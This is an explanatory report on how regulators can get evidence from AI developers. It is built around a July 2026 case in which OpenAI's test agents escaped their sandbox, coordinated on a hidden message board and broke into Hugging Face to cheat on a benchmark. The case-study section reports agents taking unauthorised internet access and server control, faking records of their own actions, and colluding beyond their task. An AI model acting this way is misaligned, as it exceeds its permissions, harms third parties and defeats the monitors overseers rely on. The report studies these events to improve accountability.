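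Moxon, writing for the news site FlightGlobal, reports a similar fall in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Incident reports from controllers then fell by 50 per cent. The number of incidents varies from year to year, but it is unlikely to have halved in both countries just after people learned that reports could become public or lead to a trial.

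Evidence from hospitals is weaker:

- *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites one hospital where reports rose by 33.6 per cent after it introduced an anonymous, confidential electronic system. Staff may simply have found the new system easier to use.
- In England, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, hospitals whose staff said that reports stayed confidential had slightly higher reporting rates. The correlation was 0.17, so confidentiality accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation between hospitals (0.17² ≈ 0.03).
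- *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a survey at one Ethiopian hospital, found that staff who feared legal penalties had about a third of the odds of reporting incidents. The survey cannot show that the fear was the cause.

The English study also found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and a standard measure of its mortality, so more reports do not necessarily mean safer care. Nearly all this evidence concerns individuals who feared blame, publicity or prosecution, so it is of little help in predicting whether a company would write franker audits if its regulator promised not to read them. There appears to be no study of how any such rule affects an AI developer's records.

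### Duties to keep records

Protection can also prevent people a company has hurt from learning what it knew. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeal court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto car. Ford's crash tests had shown the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, but the company sold the car without making cheap repairs. A privilege for all self-criticism might have kept the tests from the jury. A narrower one, like the hospitals', would let the jury see the tests but could keep out the minutes of a meeting where managers discussed them, and those minutes would be better evidence of what the managers knew.

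Casper and colleagues would instead require developers to document their risks and let outsiders examine the documents. They quote legal guidance from 2016 in which an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design fault and the email later incriminates the company. At present the company is safer if he doesn't send the email. If the law required companies to record known faults, failing to record one would itself be a breach. They also propose letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, so that having unusually little documentation would count against it.

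Thorough documentation can also reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain, according to research on nuclear security cited by Kierans and colleagues, which included work with judges, lawyers and insurers. A developer that misjudged a risk could use its records to prove that it had weighed the risk sensibly. But a duty to document doesn't make people candid. Kierans and colleagues describe how serious problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance, because the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

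Breaching such a duty has been expensive for American financial firms. Stockbroking firms must keep all staff messages about their business, generally for three years. Many employees discussed business over WhatsApp and private texts, which the firms did not keep. In December 2021, JPMorgan companies agreed to pay $200 million to two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In September 2022, a group of large banks and brokers agreed to pay about $1.8 billion. By early 2025, the SEC had acted against more than 100 firms, and the two regulators' penalties totalled more than $3 billion.

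The regulators did not have to prove that the missing messages concealed a fraud, or that anyone meant to hide them. That makes such a rule much easier to enforce than an adverse inference is to obtain, because a US federal court must usually find intent before drawing one.

The penalties changed company policy. Firms banned messaging applications or bought software to archive them, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Morgan Stanley had fined some employees, a few of them more than $1 million. In 2024 the SEC imposed no penalty on the investment bank Qatalyst Partners because it had reported itself, which gave other firms a reason to report themselves. But the regulators published no regular measure of how many business messages still went unrecorded. Later settlements mostly concerned old conduct, so they do not show whether the first fines worked. Staff may also have switched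 to phone calls, which most American brokers don't have to record.

US law places no comparable general duty on AI developers to keep staff messages. SB 53 makes them keep the full text of documents they redact, but that does not help if the reason for a release was in a chat. A duty to keep every chat would capture a lot of gossip and might lead staff to avoid the official system. A more practical duty would cover messages about releases, safety tests and incidents, and require staff to write a short note after any phone call that settles one of these matters.

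### Employees who go outside the company

Even a strict rule would leave some conversations unrecorded, but the people who took part can still describe them. In the invented release decision, the head of safety could tell a regulator what she said to the chief executive on the phone. A test engineer could tell officials that there was an earlier run and which server holds the log, so they could ask for it by date instead of requesting "all relevant results".

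SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the Act has been breached, their employer may not punish them for reporting it or use a contract to stop them. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections don't cover contractors or engineers on product teams. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but not one who reports dangerous conduct that is legal.

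In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors and former staff, from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

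Senators from both parties introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley wants to counter severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage staff from approaching the government, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no action on the bill beyond referral to a committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

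Insiders have their own biases. Someone who resigns in protest is probably more worried than the colleagues who stayed, and may have quarrelled with a manager or joined a competitor. They may know one team well and assume that the others behave the same way, or copy only the documents that support their account. Officials can avoid most of these problems by using the account to find the relevant records. If nobody recorded a remark, officials have less to check the account against, and should question the other people present separately, before those people can compare memories.

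### Four designs for AI developers

A law for AI developers could combine these approaches. It could require companies to log each major release decision, record dissent, file protected incident reports, or reconstruct a decision from their records at short notice. A company could formally comply with any of these rules while telling the regulator very little.

| Design | What the company would do | How it could comply emptily | Partial remedy |
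|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Record the tests, reasons and approvals for each major release | Write "we considered all relevant results", or call the release minor | Fixed questions, and a copy lodged before release |
| Duty to record dissent | Keep staff objections and answer them in writing | Ask everyone to tick "no objection" | A route to object in confidence to the board or regulator |
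| Protected incident reports | Let staff report failures without punishment | File embarrassing documents as "reports" to shield them | No protection for original records |
| Proof drill | Rebuild one decision from records by a deadline | Keep one showpiece file in perfect order | The official chooses the case |

In the invented release, a decision log would list both runs of the hacking test with their time limits, the person who approved the release, and her reason for relying on the shorter test. Kierans and colleagues similarly recommend documenting decisions that trade one risk against another, along with the rationale for them. The company should lodge the log with the regulator before release, so that nobody can improve the reasoning later. The company might still call the four-hour run "exploratory" and leave it out, so the rule should cover every run, including abandoned ones. The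 definition of a major release should depend on how much a model's abilities or access have changed. Otherwise, a company could split one large release into several small updates.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-known argument for recording dissent. A presidential commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know that engineers at the rocket's manufacturer still opposed it. A duty to record dissent at AI developers would require the chief executive to read and answer any written objection before a release. Staff might then object to everything to protect themselves, or stay silent because their manager would see any objection. Regulators therefore shouldn't rank companies by their number of objections, and would learn more from how well managers answered the serious ones.

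Denmark's incident-reporting law is a better model than the American law for hospitals. Danish officials read the reports but may not prosecute the people who file them, whereas the American privilege can let a hospital withhold its analysis from its regulator. An AI law could protect the employee who reports an escape and leave the company liable for anything its logs show. That would give the company a reason to discourage reports, so the regulator might offer it a lower penalty for prompt reporting, as the SEC did for Qatalyst.

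A proof drill could test whether the other records are any use. The Regulatory Review would have the company produce four things for a single decision made with AI:

- a timestamped trail of what the system received and produced, and what people then did;
- the version, instructions and settings in force at the time, with approvals for any important changes;
- the main information behind the decision, and where it came from;
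- the names of those responsible, the checks they made, and the reasons for later changes.

For a model release, the equivalent would be the complete record of its tests and approvals. The article suggests setting the deadline according to risk and context, and retesting the company once it has fixed any gaps.

More drills are more likely to find gaps in a company's records. If a developer makes 40 important decisions in a year and has no proper record of four of them, an official who picks five at random has a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four. Picking ten raises the chance to 70 per cent. Officials should also pick some cases that look risky, as FDA device inspectors now do. According to Lenz, those inspectors no longer have to take a statistical sample, but a regulator of AI developers should keep some random choices so that companies can't guess which files to tidy.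 A drill would not expose a false reason written down at the time, so officials should also interview a few of the people named in the file. Ten drills a year would be a modest burden for a company that already kept decision logs, because most of each file would already exist.

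## One incident seen through each kind of evidence: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models, datasets and code. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have published accounts of the incident, and members of Congress have asked for more. The accounts cover the same few weeks, so a reader can compare what each kind of evidence established.

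Nobody disputes the main events. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents being tested were supposed to work separately and without unrestricted internet access, but from 8 July some of them got online through a server that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems in an effort to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

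### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out within days of the attack and draws on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's staff concluded, correctly, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the staff found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site. They were still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

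Hugging Face could not tell from the log whose agents these were. It suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own unreleased model, which is what had happened.

On 27 July the company published a much more detailed timeline, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that it quotes the intruder's commands and gives times to the minute. In a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox.

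In that passage, Hugging Face described a single "autonomous AI agent". Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later used OpenAI's records to count about 700 agents (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents shared tools and stolen credentials, so Hugging Face may have had no easy way to tell them apart.

The company also had to infer the intruder's aims from its actions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Testing that impression would require the agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI had.

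When Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI models to help analyse the log, the leading commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar safeguards at OpenAI, which gave them a version of its model without the safeguards. A regulator that wanted to analyse such logs without the developer's help would need a capable model of its own.

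### OpenAI's notice of 21 July

OpenAI published its first account about a day after it found the connection. The account added the attacker's identity, which was the fact Hugging Face most needed. The two companies had worked this out together. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

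A notice written this quickly was bound to need correcting. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. In August OpenAI described the second model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also updated its disclosure to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other companies' services. The article defends such changes if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at each stage. Officials should keep every version for the same reason.

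OpenAI added that Astra, then its next flagship model, was not involved. It later disclosed in its technical report that a model from the same family had taken part in an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That attack was separate from the one on Hugging Face, and the model's final training differed from Astra's, so OpenAI's statement can be true. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that no model closely related to Astra had misbehaved that month.

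The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI on 25 July to release the agents' traces, the records of what they did, so that all researchers could study them. OpenAI promised a technical report instead. A report can explain far more than raw traces can, but readers cannot check the explanation without the traces.

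### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August. Its staff had examined server logs, security alerts and the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought. Outside advisers, among them the security company CrowdStrike, checked the key findings.

OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement is common, and OpenAI might use it to claim privilege over CrowdStrike's unpublished work. The claim could fail. In 2020 a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed the report even without a lawsuit. Any regulator that wants to know what CrowdStrike checked may first have to argue that privilege doesn't apply.

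The report describes the attack in much more detail than the July notice does. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company to store files and broke into a customer's workspace at Modal, which rents out computing power. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

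It also helps to explain why the agents behaved as they did. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were trained to be persistent, and many looked for ways to cheat when they could not find an honest solution. The unsolved tasks were only part of the cause, because OpenAI reviewed its past training and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing parts of the system they were not supposed to use.

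For anyone judging the company, the most important part of the report is its list of earlier warnings:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other on the shared software server. The team also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- **On 27 June**, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
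- **On 5 July**, after the agents' activity had made the server unavailable, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and spent that day and the next fixing the weaknesses it had found.
- **On 7 July**, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI then missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and only because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems.

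Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says, more gently, that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is a fair description of May, when the agents' notes may have seemed a curiosity. It is less convincing for 27 June, when staff had already identified the message board and the route into the network. By then they could have seen that the sandbox was failing, even if they would have needed hindsight to predict an attack on another company.

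OpenAI names no managers in its report and includes only one sentence about what they knew: in early July, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Other staff had identified the board on 27 June, so either nobody told these leaders, which would be a failure of communication, or they did not grasp what it meant, which would be a failure of judgement. OpenAI does not say which, but said that it was still reviewing how it had responded.

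The research model that led the attack was in training while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced this kind of unauthorised cooperation. If the team that noticed the cooperation in May had persuaded someone to stop it, the model might have turned out differently.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but the company is describing its own product, and it is easier to detect behaviour that is already known. An outsider could test the claim by running the monitor on the old transcripts mixed with many harmless ones, to see how often it also raises false alarms.

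### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood but was under contract to METR for the inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry.

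OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the official period as 7 to 13 July. The difference matters because the alert of 27 June, the discovery that agents controlled the server, and the decision to resume testing all came before 7 July.

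The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. The agents' chains of thought showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task but wanted to help the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group.

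OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could have learned a lot from these about how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not what proportion of the agents on the board took part, because the search was more likely to find agents that had. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, including some transcripts they already had.

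They also checked whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity. Even if all 100 messages had matched agents in the set, agents outside it could still have written up to about 3 per cent of the board's 63,000 or so text messages, or roughly 1,900. But this check is much better than taking the company's word, and a regulator could copy it.

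### Two readings of the same transcripts

The two accounts are fairly independent because the researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, although both rely on OpenAI's records. The accounts agree on most of the events but not on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's marking software worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the software would also check how they had got them.

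The researchers' explanation is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Some agents may still have been searching for solutions, especially at the start. If the researchers are right, removing the answers from the internet might not have stopped the attack.

The accounts also seem to conflict over whether the agents tampered with their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which agents had faked the record of some of their actions. OpenAI may have meant different runs or logs, because its statement comes in a discussion of training as well as testing. Officials should ask OpenAI which logs it meant, because its monitors might be relying on records that agents can falsify.

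The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. They saw no sign of anything more ambitious, but they acknowledge that a successful fake might leave no trace in a transcript. Hugging Face's own logs provide a partial check.

### What the researchers could not find out

Their agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question, which was sensible but also the most likely to shift some of the blame away from the company. None of the seven covered when OpenAI's staff had learned of the behaviour or why they had let the tests continue. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation.

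The researchers could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the researchers from repeating the test with, for example, only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked anyone.

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, and it produced well over a thousand pages. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers found that it had missed a large amount of data and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. They expect other errors remain, and could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

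Redactions removed some of what Delangue had asked for. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The researchers say that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

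These limits do little to weaken the main findings about the agents, which rest on thousands of messages and are largely supported by OpenAI's own report. But the inquiry cannot support any conclusion about OpenAI's managers. A news report that "independent investigators examined the incident" would be true, but could mislead readers into thinking that outsiders had examined the company's decisions.

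### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress began asking about those decisions in August. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. His office said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2 September 2026) that both companies had supplied some information but neither had given what the members asked for. OpenAI had published its technical report a week earlier, so Casar apparently wanted more than it contained.

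Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the next request. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) broke the news on 10 September that he was investigating OpenAI. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that he directed this criticism at OpenAI's leadership. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Democrats sent OpenAI their own questions.

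Hawley had identified the biggest gap in the published accounts, but companies do not have to answer a senator's letter. On 30 September he chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (RedState, 2026) reports his claim that Sam Altman had declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he called for developers to publish more about such incidents. Painter was well placed to describe the agents, but METR had not investigated OpenAI's managers. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

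Hawley spent much of the hearing discussing a bill he was planning. It would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be central evidence under such a law, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew.

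As of December 2026, it is unclear whether OpenAI has answered Hawley's 16 questions. It may have replied in private. The FTC and the European Commission have since made formal demands, but have not published any answers.

### Where the logs stop

The table shows which questions each source has answered in public. It combines OpenAI's July notice with its technical report.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Replies to Congress |
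|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Thousands of actions, mostly against its own systems | A detailed account, from the first escape to the attack on OpenAI itself | How about 1,200 agents cooperated, and their reasoning | Nothing new made public |
| How far did it spread? | Its own systems | Hugging Face, OpenAI's systems and accounts at other companies | Outside the agreed questions | Nothing new made public |
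| Who at OpenAI knew, and when? | Could not tell | Dates of alerts; no names; one sentence about leaders | Not among the agreed questions | No answer made public |
| Why did testing continue? | Could not tell | The on-call advice and the repairs, but no reasons for the advice | Not among the agreed questions | No answer made public to Hawley's criticism |
| Had it happened before? | Could not tell | Yes, there was unauthorised communication and internet access in May | Outside the agreed questions, though staff mentioned message boards since May | Nothing new made public |

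Machine logs were good but imperfect evidence on the first two questions. Two groups read overlapping transcripts, some of which contained faked entries, and disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face had thousands of log entries but could not identify the attacker until it and OpenAI compared records. The account of how far the attack spread also depends heavily on OpenAI, because METR and Redwood did not check it.

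Logs also helped establish what OpenAI knew. The alert times prove that its monitoring detected unusual activity two weeks before the break-in, and the company has confirmed that its staff investigated. OpenAI presumably also has a system that tracks security incidents and automatically records who opens each file. If those records showed that one of the leaders who supposedly did not know about the message board had opened the 27 June file before 7 July, OpenAI would have to explain its statement about them.

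Logs of this kind are unlikely to show why testing continued. The restart on 7 July has a plausible innocent explanation, since OpenAI had just repaired the server and may have thought the problem was solved. The advice of 27 June is harder to explain. The on-call staff may have thought that the agents could do no harm outside the test, or that only a manager could stop an expensive run. They may also have known that the results were due. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and only the last would come close to what Hawley called reckless.

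An investigator should ask for the incident files of 27 June and 5 July, the messages between the on-call staff and the team running the tests, and any approval OpenAI gave for the restart. The investigator should also ask who learned of the message board from the team that noticed it in May. If the on-call staff gave their advice by phone, somebody with the power to take testimony would have to ask them their reasons.
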